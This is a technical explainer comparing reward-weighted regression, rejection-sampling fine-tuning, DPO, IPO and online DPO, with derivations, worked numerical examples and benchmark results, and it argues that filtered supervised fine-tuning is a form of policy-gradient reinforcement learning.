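A pass/fail filter shares RWR's bias towards prompts that the model already solves. Suppose developers sample 100 answers to each of three problems that the model solves 90%, 10% and 0.1% of the time. The filter keeps 90, 10 and 0.1 answers on average. The easiest problem therefore supplies 90% of the training data, although the model has the least to learn from it, and nine times in ten the filter keeps no answers to the hardest problem.

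This imbalance arises because the loss in ReST-EM drops the normalization used in expectation-maximization. The E-step defines a distribution that sums to one for each prompt, which would give every solvable prompt the same total weight. The ReST-EM loss instead counts every accepted answer once, so a prompt's weight is proportional to the model's success rate on it.

Capping the number of accepted answers per prompt reduces the imbalance. A cap of ten leaves the first two problems with ten answers each, but discards 80 correct answers to the easy one. Removing duplicates has a similar effect when easy problems produce many copies of the same solution. Developers could also keep all the answers and divide each one's weight by the number accepted for its prompt. But then the only accepted answer to a hard problem would count as much as 90 answers to an easy one combined, even if it reached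 the right number by faulty reasoning.

With a learned reward model, developers can train on the highest-scoring answers overall or on the highest-scoring answer to each prompt. In Lambert's example, with five prompts and four answers each, selecting the top five overall takes two answers from one prompt and none from another. Selecting the best answer to each prompt limits each prompt to one answer. It also avoids comparing scores from different prompts, which a Bradley-Terry reward model does not put on a common scale.

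Caps can't help a prompt with no accepted answers. Drawing more samples can, but a 95% chance of at least one success takes about 300 draws at a 1% pass rate and 3,000 at 0.1%. Le Roux and colleagues describe the discarded failures as wasted computation. Zelikman and colleagues found that STaR's loop eventually stopped solving new training problems, because failed problems gave it no training signal. Their remedy, rationalization, is to give the model the correct answer as a hint, have it generate reasoning that leads to that answer, and train on the reasoning as if the model had produced it without the hint. This made accuracy rise especially quickly on the addition task.

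Rationalization changes the source of the data by sampling answers from the model conditioned on the solution. A model given the final number can write an invalid argument that ends there. Singh and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that rationalization substantially increased the number of solutions with a correct answer but incorrect reasoning, and they left it out of ReST-EM.

### Use in current training

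Developers now often use RFT between stages of RL. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), Tencent's report on a vision-language model for robots and other physical tasks, describes such a pipeline and credits the RFT recipe to DeepSeek's 2025 work on reasoning models. The first RL stage uses GRPO, a policy-gradient algorithm, to teach the model to reason. The resulting model then generates four answers to each question in a large set, and three filters select among them. One checks the final answer, another uses a language model to judge the reasoning, and the last favours questions on which the four answers agree. About a million examples remain.

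Tencent's developers fine-tuned the checkpoint from the end of pre-training, rather than the RL policy, on the selected reasoning together with other data. They reasoned that extending reasoning to many questions with RL takes a lot of resources, and that the RL policy had become too narrow. A second RL stage then started from the new model. RFT here transfers what RL has found into a broader model, much as ReST-EM returns to its base model after each round.

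The agreement filter probably makes the training set easier. If all four answers had to be correct, a question that the model solves 90% of the time would pass the filter in 66% of cases, and one that it solves half the time would pass in 6%. Tencent balanced the questions by type of skill, but that does not balance them by difficulty.

The final model averaged 65.6 points on 38 benchmarks, compared with 57.2 for its predecessor. The two models also differ in data, architecture and RL, so the gain can't be attributed to RFT alone. The code that accompanies Lambert's book includes a cleaner test, which trains one model on the answers that a reward model selects and another on the same number of random answers from the same pool. The selection helped only if the first model does better.

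*Learning Better Reasoning for Generative Recommendation with Semantic IDs* (Zhu, Zhao et al., 2026) examines the selection step in a system that predicts a shopper's next purchase. A teacher model writes several chains of reasoning about the shopper's history, and a frozen scoring model measures how much each chain raises the log-probability of the item the shopper bought. The system trains on each shopper's best chain, skips shoppers for whom no chain helps, and then continues training with GRPO. In ablations, most of the benefit of selection came from ranking the chains, and less from rejecting unhelpful ones. A pass/fail filter would only reject the unhelpful chains and weight the rest equally.

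## DPO: a classification loss on pairs of answers

RWR and RFT need a score or a verdict for each answer. Annotators usually supply comparisons instead, so with human feedback both methods depend on a reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on those comparisons without a separate reward model. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) derived the DPO loss from the KL-regularized objective.

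### From the optimum to the loss

The derivation starts from the formula for the optimal policy, rearranged to give the reward. If π_r is the policy that is optimal for a reward r, then

r(x,y) = β·log(π_r(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β·log Z(x).

Any policy therefore determines the reward for which it is optimal, except for the term with Z(x), which is too costly to compute.

The Bradley-Terry model removes the obstacle, since it depends only on the difference between two rewards. Two answers to the same prompt share the term β·log Z(x), which cancels:

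P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(β·log(π_r(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x)) − β·log(π_r(y₂|x)/π_ref(y₂|x))).

Everything on the right is a probability that a language model can compute. DPO replaces π_r with the policy in training, π_θ, and minimizes the negative log-likelihood of the recorded choices, with y_w the preferred answer and y_l the rejected one:

L(θ) = −E[log σ(β·log(π_θ(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β·log(π_θ(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)))].

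This is the logistic loss used to train a reward model, with r̂(x,y) = β·log(π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) in place of the reward model's score. Rafailov and colleagues call r̂ the implicit reward.

Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, restricting rewards to scores of this form loses no generality. Rewards that differ only by a constant for each prompt imply the same preferences and the same optimal policy, and each family of such rewards contains one that can be written as β times a log ratio. In the three-answer example at β = 1, the implicit rewards of π* are −0.84, 0.16 and 1.16, which are the original rewards of 0, 1 and 2 with log Z = 0.84 subtracted from each.

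Each training pair requires four log-probabilities, two from the policy and two from the reference model. Lambert notes that developers can compute the reference values once before training, which halves peak memory use. The derivation does not depend on which model wrote the answers. In the original procedure, the reference model writes both answers to each prompt and people choose between them. When the pairs come from an unknown model, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tune the reference model on the preferred answers to bring it closer to the source of the data.

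### The gradient

Let u be the difference in implicit reward between the preferred and the rejected answer. The derivative of −log σ(u) is −σ(−u), so

∇L = −β·E[σ(r̂(x,y_l) − r̂(x,y_w))·(∇log π_θ(y_w|x) − ∇log π_θ(y_l|x))].

Training moves against this gradient. The term ∇log π_θ(y_w|x) is the ordinary SFT gradient and raises the likelihood of the preferred answer. The term with the minus sign lowers the likelihood of the rejected answer. RWR and RFT have no such negative gradient.

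The factor in front of them measures how badly the implicit reward ranks the pair. It is 0.5 for a tie, 0.88 if the rejected answer leads by two points, 0.12 if the preferred answer leads by two and 0.007 if it leads by five. Pairs that the policy already ranks correctly by a wide margin therefore have little further effect. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this factor could cause the model to degenerate.

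The factor does not reflect how much better the preferred answer is. A narrow preference between two decent letters counts as much as a preference for a good letter over an insulting one, unless the developers record more than which letter was preferred. The loss also depends only on the margin between the two answers, so it can fall while both become less likely, which is known as likelihood displacement.

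### One pair from the three-answer example

Suppose annotators compare only A and C, whose rewards are 0 and 2. They prefer C with probability σ(2), or about 0.88, so about 12% of the labels favour A. The policy is a table of logits, with one free number s_y for each answer y and π(y) proportional to e^(s_y). The difference log π(C) − log π(A) is then s_C − s_A, so each gradient step moves these two logits by equal amounts in opposite directions and leaves B's unchanged.

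Some labels favour C and others favour A, so at a margin of u, the net push towards C is proportional to 0.88 − σ(u), which is 0.38 at the start and zero at u = 2. With β = 1, training stops when C's logit has risen by 1 and A's has fallen by 1.

| Answer | Reference probability | Change in logit | Reference probability × e^change | Probability after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | −1 | 0.184 | 0.215 |
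| B | 0.4 | 0 | 0.400 | 0.467 |
| C | 0.1 | +1 | 0.272 | 0.318 |

Dividing the fourth column by its sum, 0.856, gives exactly π*. The loss falls from 0.69 to 0.37 and cannot go lower because the minority labels contradict the rest.

DPO gets B's probability right by luck. B's reward of 1 is midway between the other two, so the optimum leaves its logit unchanged relative to the average of theirs. If B's reward were 0, π* would give B a probability of 0.24, and if it were 2, a probability of 0.70. The comparisons between A and C would be the same in both cases, so DPO would still give B a probability of 0.47.

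The data do not determine that 0.47, because every policy that makes C 1.48 times as likely as A reaches the same minimum loss. One such policy gives B 1% of the time, and another gives B 90% of the time and C only 6%, less than the 10% that C started with. Training arrived at 0.47 here because the policy was a table of logits and B's entry did not change. In a neural network the answers share parameters, so an update meant for A and C also changes the probability of B, and the labels do not constrain the direction of that change.

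A reward model fitted to the same labels would have the same gap, since nothing in its loss fixes B's score. But the RL stage then samples B, uses whatever score the reward model gives it and applies a KL penalty for any change, whereas DPO has no term for B.

### When Bradley-Terry does not hold

Besides coverage, the equivalence between DPO and reward-model training followed by RL depends on a model that links rewards to observed preferences. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) points out that both methods need one. Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 70% of the time. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle. With equal numbers of comparisons, the best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three answers the same score, so the policy stays at the reference model.

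*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) proves that DPO and RLHF have the same optimal policies even when preferences violate Bradley-Terry, provided that a best-fitting reward exists and RLHF uses it. A wrong preference model therefore gives both methods the same wrong target.

When annotators always prefer one answer to another, a best-fitting reward may not exist, because Bradley-Terry can match their preferences only with an infinite difference in reward. The DPO optimum then gives the losing answer zero probability, however large β is, so the KL penalty has no effect. Small samples produce this situation even when people disagree. A single label is always unanimous, and ten labels comparing A and C would all favour C 28% of the time.

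Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that RLHF is less exposed to this problem because reward models underfit in practice. Developers regularize them, so their scores stay finite and the KL penalty continues to constrain the policy. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this protection. Developers can stop DPO early, before the margins grow too large, but the resulting policy depends on the stopping time as well as on β.

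### IPO: a fixed margin

Identity preference optimization (IPO), which Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose as a remedy, changes the objective:

maximize E[P(y preferred to y′)] − β·KL(π‖π_ref), with y drawn from π and y′ from a fixed policy μ.

The objective uses P, the probability that an answer is preferred, in place of the reward. Under Bradley-Terry, RLHF and DPO in effect maximize the log-odds, log(P/(1−P)), which have no upper limit. Raising P from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 2.3 to the log-odds, while raising it from 0.5 to 0.6 adds only 0.4. IPO maximizes P itself, so the same two improvements add 0.009 and 0.1, and the value can't exceed 1.

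The objective leads to a squared loss on pairs:

L(θ) = E[(log(π_θ(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − log(π_θ(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) − 1/(2β))²].

DPO keeps widening the margin of a pair as long as the labels agree, while IPO narrows it once it exceeds 1/(2β). If two answers start out equally likely and everyone prefers the first, DPO's optimum gives the first answer every time. IPO's optimum gives it 51% of the time at β = 10, 62% at β = 1 and 99% at β = 0.1. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues also trained small policies on three answers, with one recorded choice per pair and choices that formed a consistent ranking. DPO converged to the top answer at every β they tried, and IPO stayed close to the reference when β was large. Their experiments did not include language models.

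IPO can be safer than DPO, but it does not always reach π*. On the mixed labels for A and C at β = 1, IPO settles at a margin of 0.38, while DPO reaches the correct value of 2. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) gives an explicit formula showing that IPO's optimum also depends on μ, the policy that supplies the competing answers.

A fixed margin may also be too small to reverse the order of two answers. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that IPO's target is the reference model's log ratio plus 1/(2β). C starts at a fifth of A's probability, so the log ratio of C to A is −1.61. Even if every annotator preferred C, IPO would make C more likely than A only for β below 0.31.

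Neither loss determines the probability of an individual answer. According to *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023), both control the ratio within a pair but let each answer's probability drift from its reference value. B's problem in the example therefore remains under IPO. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that if a third answer never appears in a comparison, infinitely many policies minimize the IPO loss.

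### When the network cannot represent the optimum

The derivation of DPO treats the policy as a table in which each answer's probability can be set independently, but a language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible answers. In *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) show that when no setting of the parameters reproduces the true reward, DPO finds the implicit reward whose predicted preferences come closest to the true ones, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the data.

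Their counterexample has three answers, here called D, E and F, with rewards 2, 3 and 1. The reference model gives each answer with probability 1/3. The policy has a single parameter θ and gives the answers with probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1, so it cannot make D more likely without making E less likely. Suppose almost all comparisons are between D and F. Annotators prefer D, and at β = 1 the DPO loss is lowest near θ = 1.

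| Method, at β = 1 | θ | D (reward 2) | E (reward 3) | F (reward 1) | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 2.00 |
| DPO, only D and F compared | 1.0 | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 1.85 |
| KL-regularized RL with the true reward | −1.0 | 0.09 | 0.66 | 0.25 | 2.42 |

DPO has nearly eliminated the best answer and left the policy worse than the reference model, even though the DPO loss fell from 0.69 to 0.58. Every label was correct, and the result would be the same with unlimited data and perfect optimization. RL with the same one-parameter policy improves the policy, because the RL objective includes E's reward. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) notes more generally that a lower DPO loss does not guarantee a higher expected reward.

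The outcome depends on how often people compare each pair. If all the comparisons were between D and E, θ would settle at −0.5, and with equal numbers for every pair it would settle at about −0.43. Either value would improve the policy. Gopalan and colleagues stress that the failure can occur even when every answer has a substantial reference probability, since in their example each starts at a third. Coverage therefore has to take into account how often each pair is compared, as well as whether good answers are within the reference model's range.

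A policy with one parameter is an extreme case, so the example cannot show how often large networks fail this way. Some indirect evidence comes from AuxDPO, a modified loss that adds a trainable correction to the implicit reward of every answer in the dataset. A penalty keeps these corrections close to directions that would not change the RL solution, so they can account for the part of the reward that the network cannot represent.

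Gopalan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, and tested it on MMLU-Pro, which has multiple-choice questions from many subjects. Accuracy was 25.4% before fine-tuning, 27.1% after DPO, 31.7% after IPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. When they trained on preference pairs built from MMLU-Pro, DPO reached 46.6% and AuxDPO 52.0%. AuxDPO's gains fit their diagnosis but do not establish it, because the extra variables and the penalty could also help for other reasons, such as absorbing noisy labels.

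### Online DPO

Standard DPO uses a fixed set of comparisons. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) attributes this to the cost and delay of collecting human feedback. Online DPO uses the same loss but creates new comparisons during training. At each step, the current policy generates several answers to a prompt, a judge ranks them, and the DPO loss is applied to a pair of them. *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used a language model as the judge. The version in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) samples K answers, scores them with a reward model and pairs the highest-scoring with the lowest-scoring.

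Sampling new pairs would determine B's probability in the three-answer example, because two draws from the reference model differ 58% of the time and most of the differing pairs include B. The useful comparisons also change as the policy improves. Pairs of B and C make up 8% of all pairs at first and 30% once the policy reaches π*, but a fixed dataset would keep the original proportions.

Online DPO brings back the judge and the generation step that DPO had removed, but it still doesn't need the value network that PPO trains to estimate expected reward.

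The optimum depends on how the judge labels pairs. If a reward model always marks the higher-scoring answer as the winner, every preference becomes certain and the margins have no finite optimum. To keep π* as the target, the judge would have to label y₁ as the winner with probability σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)). Pairing the best of K answers with the worst makes the labels more reliable but discards information about small differences in reward.

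Developers must also decide whether to keep the original reference model. If they do, the target stays at π*. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) analyses a variant in which each round's policy becomes the reference for the next, and proves that it converges to the target in a simplified linear model. If the policy can reach each round's optimum, moving the reference causes the same drift as repeated RWR.

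### DPO in recent training recipes

DPO spread quickly once developers found that it needs unusually low learning rates. Lambert lists Llama 3 Instruct, Nemotron 4 340B and Tülu 3 among the 2024 models that used DPO or a variant. Two openly documented models from 2025, Olmo 3 from the Allen Institute for AI and SmolLM3 from Hugging Face, also used DPO or a variant.

Preference data for DPO rarely come from people. In most popular datasets, a strong language model rates answers that other models wrote. Tülu 3 included answers from the model being trained in a larger pool, so that the comparisons would cover text the model was likely to produce. Olmo 3 and SmolLM3 independently arrived at another approach, in which Qwen3 32B, a mid-sized open model, wrote the preferred answers and the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B wrote the rejected ones. Lambert connects this choice with the "delta learning" hypothesis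 that the contrast between the two answers matters more than which models wrote them.

The mathematics of DPO explains what such pairs teach. Let p be the larger model's distribution over answers and q the smaller model's. If one answer comes from each and nobody filters the pairs, the probability that y₁ is the preferred one is

p(y₁)q(y₂)/[p(y₁)q(y₂) + p(y₂)q(y₁)] = σ(log(p(y₁)/q(y₁)) − log(p(y₂)/q(y₂))).

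Bradley-Terry therefore holds exactly, with log(p/q) as the reward. An answer gets a high reward if the larger model is much more likely to write it than the smaller one. Correct reasoning should raise the reward, but so will any habit of length or tone that distinguishes the two models. Using a judge introduces similar distortions. Lambert notes that models such as GPT-4 tend to favour longer answers and answers that resemble their own.

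## The case that these losses are already reinforcement learning

RWR, RFT and DPO have different derivations, but their training steps look much the same. Each step takes some answers, computes the gradient of each answer's log-likelihood, multiplies it by a number and adds up the results:

Δθ ∝ Σ_i w_i·∇log π_θ(y_i|x_i).

A policy gradient has this form too. In *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, Qin and Springenberg (2025) point out that DeepSeek had already expressed SFT, RFT, DPO, PPO and GRPO in one such formula in a 2024 report. On this view, the methods differ only in where the answers come from and how much weight each answer gets.

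The table applies the formula to the methods described so far and to REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient algorithm. In the DPO rows, u is the implicit reward of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected answer. The GRPO row leaves out clipping, the KL penalty and division by answer length.

| Method | Source of the answers | Weight on an answer | Sign of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| RWR | Reference model or recent policies | exp(r/β), or a positive r | Positive |
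| RFT | Another model, the reference model, or the current model in rounds | 1 if kept, 0 if not | Never negative |
| DPO | Fixed set of pairs | βσ(−u) if preferred, −βσ(−u) if rejected | Both |
| Online DPO | Current policy | Same as DPO | Both |
| REINFORCE, reward 1 or 0 | Current policy | r | Never negative |
| REINFORCE with a baseline b | Current policy | r − b | Both |
| GRPO | Current policy, in groups | (r − group mean)/(group standard deviation) | Both |

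The supervised methods and the RL methods cannot be distinguished by where the answers come from or by the sign of the weights. Online DPO samples answers from the current policy, as GRPO does, and plain REINFORCE with a pass/fail reward never uses a negative weight.

### One step of filtered training

Suppose a developer draws N answers to a prompt from the current policy, keeps those that pass a verifier, and takes one SFT step on them. Let r(y) be 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. If the developer divides by the number of answers drawn, the step is

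(1/N)·Σ_i r(y_i)·∇log π_θ(y_i|x).

This is the REINFORCE update for a reward of 1 or 0, term by term. Because π·∇log π equals ∇π, its average is

E[r(y)·∇log π_θ(y|x)] = Σ_y r(y)·∇π_θ(y|x) = ∇p(x),

where p(x) is the policy's pass rate on the prompt. One step of filtered likelihood training on fresh samples is therefore a step of RL that raises the pass rate.

If B and C pass in the three-answer example, the pass rate is 0.5. With one logit per answer, the expected step changes the logits of A, B and C in proportion to −0.25, 0.20 and 0.05. A's probability falls even though the loss contains no term for A.

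Many SFT implementations divide by the number of answers they train on. If a developer does this separately for each prompt, the objective changes. The kept answers are draws from the policy conditioned on passing, so their average gradient is

E[∇log π_θ(y|x) | pass] = ∇p(x)/p(x) = ∇log p(x).

Training now raises the logarithm of the pass rate, so an improvement from 1% to 2% counts as much as one from 50% to 100%. Under REINFORCE, the second improvement counts fifty times as much as the first.

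Sampling limits this extra weight on hard prompts, because a prompt with no accepted answer contributes nothing. With N draws, the expected step is ∇p multiplied by [1 − (1−p)^N]/p. For N = 100, the multiplier is 1.1 at a pass rate of 90% and 10 at 10%. At 0.1% it is 95, whereas unlimited sampling would give 1,000. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025) criticizes the usual practice of drawing the same number of answers for every prompt because it favors easy prompts.

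The first step of DPO also fits the pattern if the reference model wrote both answers in each pair, as in the original procedure. All margins are zero at the start, so every preferred answer has weight β/2 and every rejected answer −β/2. Averaged over pairs, the step is

2β·E[P(y)·∇log π_θ(y|x)],

where P(y) is the probability that annotators prefer y to another answer from the same model. This is REINFORCE with the win rate as the reward.

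### What a baseline changes

GRPO gives failures negative weights by subtracting the group's average reward, while RFT discards them. On fresh samples, this difference disappears from the average step. For any baseline b that does not depend on the answer,

E[b·∇log π_θ(y|x)] = b·Σ_y ∇π_θ(y|x) = 0,

because the probabilities always sum to one and their changes cancel. (GRPO's average includes the answer's own reward, which shrinks the expected step slightly but leaves its direction alone.)

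*Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* sets the baseline to the pass rate p and splits the gradient by outcome:

∇p = p(1−p)·E[∇log π_θ | pass] − (1−p)p·E[∇log π_θ | fail].

Successes contribute a fraction 1−p of this step and failures contribute a fraction p. If the model solves a prompt nine times in ten, nine tenths of the expected step comes from making failures less likely. A developer who discarded the failures and gave each success a weight of 1 would still get the same expected step.

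Negative weights still reduce noise. In the example where B and C pass, the variance of a one-sample update, summed over the three logits, is 0.265 without a baseline and 0.040 with a baseline of 0.5. Without the baseline, a developer would need almost seven times as many samples for the same precision.

The noise is easier to see in small batches. If all eight sampled answers to a prompt pass, filtered SFT raises the likelihood of those eight at the expense of correct answers it did not sample. GRPO's advantages are all zero in this case, so the policy does not change. The random updates from filtered SFT cancel on average, but over many steps they can concentrate the policy on fewer answers.

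When the answers come from an older policy μ, subtracting b also changes the average gradient. The average of ∇log π_θ is no longer zero, so the subtraction pushes the policy away from the answers μ tended to write. The loss doesn't limit this push, because a log-likelihood can fall indefinitely. Le Roux and colleagues note that training on positive examples alone has a bounded objective. It also keeps the policy closer to μ, which limits progress until developers draw new samples.

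GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. For a pass/fail reward and a large group, this standard deviation is √(p(1−p)), so the division changes how much each prompt counts. The next table gives the factor by which each method multiplies ∇p, assuming enough samples.

| Pass rate | REINFORCE | Filtered SFT, averaged per prompt | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 1.1 | 3.3 |
| 50% | 1 | 2 | 2 |
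| 10% | 1 | 10 | 3.3 |
| 1% | 1 | 100 | 10 |

GRPO gives the same factor to prompts with 10% and 90% pass rates, while filtered SFT gives the harder prompt a much larger factor. These are different objectives, but a developer could use either set of factors with a likelihood loss or a policy gradient.

### Curated data and a loosening bound

The identity so far covers only answers from the current policy, but Qin and Springenberg extend the argument to curated datasets. They treat such a dataset as the answers from a reference policy π_ref that passed a filter, each with a reward of 1. SFT on the dataset then maximizes the same lower bound on expected reward as SFT on a model's own correct answers, and the bound again loosens as the policy moves away from π_ref.

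Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on filtered data can improve a policy without making it optimal, as a choice between two levers shows. The left lever gives a reward of 1 half the time, and the right lever always does. A reference policy pulls each equally often, and the filter keeps only the successes, so a third of the kept data are left pulls. SFT reproduces that proportion, which raises the average reward from 3/4 to 5/6, but the best policy always pulls the right lever and gets an average of 1.

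This failure requires the same action to succeed on some occasions and fail on others. An exact verifier always gives the same complete answer the same verdict, so a policy that fitted the filtered answers perfectly would always pass. A real model fits them imperfectly. It may learn to start with a method that works half the time without learning to carry it out correctly. Starting with that method then sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails, as pulling the left lever does.

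Qin and Springenberg's remedy, importance-weighted SFT, multiplies each kept answer's log-likelihood by q(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), where q is a slightly older copy of the policy in training. When q equals the current policy, the bound is exact and its gradient is the policy gradient. In the two-lever example, each round of exact fitting doubles the odds of pulling the right lever, so the average reward rises from 0.75 to 0.83, 0.90 and 0.94, and approaches 1. RWR with fresh samples would give the same results, so in this example the weights replace resampling.

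They cannot replace it fully for long texts. An answer's ratio is the product of its tokens' ratios, so if each of 1,000 tokens becomes 1% more likely, the answer's ratio reaches about 21,000. A few answers with large ratios would dominate training, so Qin and Springenberg clip and smooth the weights.

They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 reasoning traces, with the weighting and with ordinary SFT. The weighted model scored 66.7% on AIME 2024, a 30-problem mathematics competition, against 56.7% for ordinary SFT, a difference of three problems. It scored 64.1% against 60.6% on the difficult science questions of GPQA Diamond, and the two were nearly equal on the easier MATH-500. The traces came from one of Google's Gemini models, whose probabilities the researchers could not obtain, so they used Qwen's own starting probabilities for π_ref. This breaks the link to expected reward, because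 the formula uses the probabilities of the policy that generated the data. The experiment therefore supports the weighting as a heuristic more than it supports the theory.

Their robot-control experiments follow the theory more closely, because they estimate π_ref from the full dataset. On recordings of expert behaviour in three simulated walking and running tasks, importance-weighted SFT roughly matched the best of four RL algorithms designed for fixed data. On recordings of mixed quality, it scored 40.9, 85.0 and 75.8, while the best RL algorithm for each task scored 45.5, 95.0 and 81.8.

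### SFT as a policy gradient with a badly scaled reward

Another version of the argument needs no filter. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning*, describe SFT as a policy gradient on fixed data in which every advantage equals 1. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, rewrite it as an average over the policy's own answers:

∇log π_θ(y*|x) = E[(1[y = y*]/π_θ(y|x))·∇log π_θ(y|x)], with y drawn from π_θ.

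The demonstrated answer is y*, and 1[y = y*] is 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise. In RL terms, SFT rewards only an exact copy of the demonstration, and the reward is larger when the model was less likely to produce that copy. Wu and colleagues argue that this inverse scaling causes overfitting to rare tokens and poor performance on new problems.

Their dynamic fine-tuning (DFT) cancels the scaling by multiplying each token's loss by the token's current probability, which the gradient treats as a constant. This raises the sum of the demonstrated tokens' probabilities instead of the sum of their logarithms, as SFT does. For a token with probability π, SFT pushes its logit up with strength 1−π and DFT with strength π(1−π). At a probability of 90% the strengths are similar, 0.10 and 0.09, but at 1% they are 0.99 and 0.0099, so DFT has little effect on tokens to which the model gives a low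 probability.

Wu and colleagues also say that the factor 1/π makes gradients excessively large, but this is doubtful. SFT trains directly on the given answer instead of sampling answers and looking for a match, so the factor cancels exactly with the probability of a match. The gradient on any single logit never exceeds 1 in magnitude. DFT is better understood as changing how much each token counts in the loss.

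Wu and colleagues trained five models on 100,000 worked mathematics solutions and averaged accuracy over five benchmarks. They reported that SFT raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's accuracy from 15.9% to 18.0%, while DFT raised it to 31.6%. DFT also beat SFT on the other four models, by 1.4 to 13.5 percentage points.

Later tests confirm DFT's advantage over SFT in mathematics but differ in the size they found. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* trained Qwen2.5-7B on 10,000 examples from the same source and reported 27.8% for DFT and 16.7% for SFT. *GFT* (Gan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) found much smaller average leads across six mathematics benchmarks, of about 3 points for the two Qwen2.5-Math models and less than 1 point for DeepSeekMath-7B-Instruct.

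Much of the disagreement comes from the SFT baseline. On the AMC 2023 competition problems, Wu and colleagues report 18.8% for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B after SFT and 38.1% after DFT. Gan and colleagues report 31.3% and 36.4% for the same model. DFT scores about the same in both papers, but SFT scores far higher in the newer one. The training and evaluation settings differ, so the figures don't show which baseline is more representative. They do make it hard to attribute all of the original gain to the corrected reward.

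Outside mathematics, DFT can lower accuracy. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* also trained LLaMA-2-7B on 10,000 medical questions. Average accuracy was 31.4% before training, 33.4% after SFT and 29.2% after DFT. With 100,000 questions, DFT overtook SFT, by 38.1% to 35.7%. The paper attributes the loss of accuracy to drift, in which DFT favours examples that are already likely and makes them even more likely, until training concentrates on a shrinking part of the data. Adding a KL penalty for moving away from the starting model raised accuracy to 42.0% with 10,000 questions and 40.0% with 100,000.

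The weights suggest a further reason. A medical fact that the model does not know appears in the data as low-probability tokens, which DFT barely trains on. A mathematics solution mostly recombines steps to which a model trained on mathematics already gives high probability. SFT teaches a model new information through the same inverse-probability scaling that looks like a defect in RL terms.

### GRPO as filtered fine-tuning

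*RL in Name Only?* (Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues, 2025) starts from GRPO and works back towards SFT. It examines two assumptions in the usual model of text generation as an RL problem. The first is that the state is just the prompt plus the tokens written so far. The second is that the reward arrives at the end and counts equally for every token. Together these assumptions turn a sequence of decisions into a single choice among complete answers, which RL researchers call a contextual bandit.

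Their reduction of GRPO then takes four steps:

1. Drop the KL penalty, which several earlier papers found to have little effect.
2. Assume that the policy has moved so little since sampling that GRPO's clipping never applies.
3. Take the advantage outside the sum over tokens, since every token in an answer shares it.
4. Separate the answers that pass from those that fail.

The result raises the likelihood of correct answers and lowers that of incorrect ones. If the model's pass rate on a prompt is p, correct answers have weight √((1−p)/p) and incorrect ones have weight −√(p/(1−p)). For a prompt that the model solves one time in ten, these weights are 3 and −0.33. Samineni and colleagues call this filtered iterative SFT with negative examples, and in their experiments a version with equal weights reached accuracy similar to GRPO's.

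The algebra is correct, but it shows that their version of SFT is a policy gradient at least as much as it shows that GRPO is supervised. On fresh samples, weights of 1 for a pass and −1 for a failure give an expected step of 2∇p, ignoring length, which is REINFORCE with a larger step size.

The two assumptions do not take GRPO outside RL either. When a model answers one prompt without outside input, the text so far is the whole state. When the only reward comes at the end, giving every token the full advantage yields the correct policy gradient, and estimating a separate value for each token would only reduce the noise. The assumptions become restrictive for agents that use tools, because they read text they did not write and could not fully predict.

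The division by answer length, however, distorts the gradient. The expected step becomes the gradient of E[(r − b)/length] with b held fixed, so the baseline no longer cancels. The update favors shorter answers when they are correct and longer answers when they are incorrect. A wrong answer of 400 tokens gets a quarter of the per-token penalty of a wrong answer of 100 tokens. Samineni and colleagues argue that this bias explains much of the growth in answer length that DeepSeek interpreted as deeper reasoning. A later variant, Dr. GRPO, removes the divisions by length and by standard deviation.

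Samineni and colleagues also suggest that current RL may only refine abilities the base model already has. The reduction cannot establish this, because it describes single updates, and updates compound. For example, if an answer's odds start at one in a million and double in each of twenty rounds, the model ends up giving that answer about half the time.

### From one step to a whole run

In the two-lever example, SFT on the filtered data and REINFORCE initially push the policy in exactly the same direction, but they end at different policies. Once the policy pulls right two thirds of the time, it matches the filtered data, so the SFT gradient is zero and the average reward stays at 5/6. At that policy, the REINFORCE gradient on the right lever's logit has only fallen from 0.125 to 0.111, and REINFORCE continues to push until the policy always pulls right and earns a reward of 1.

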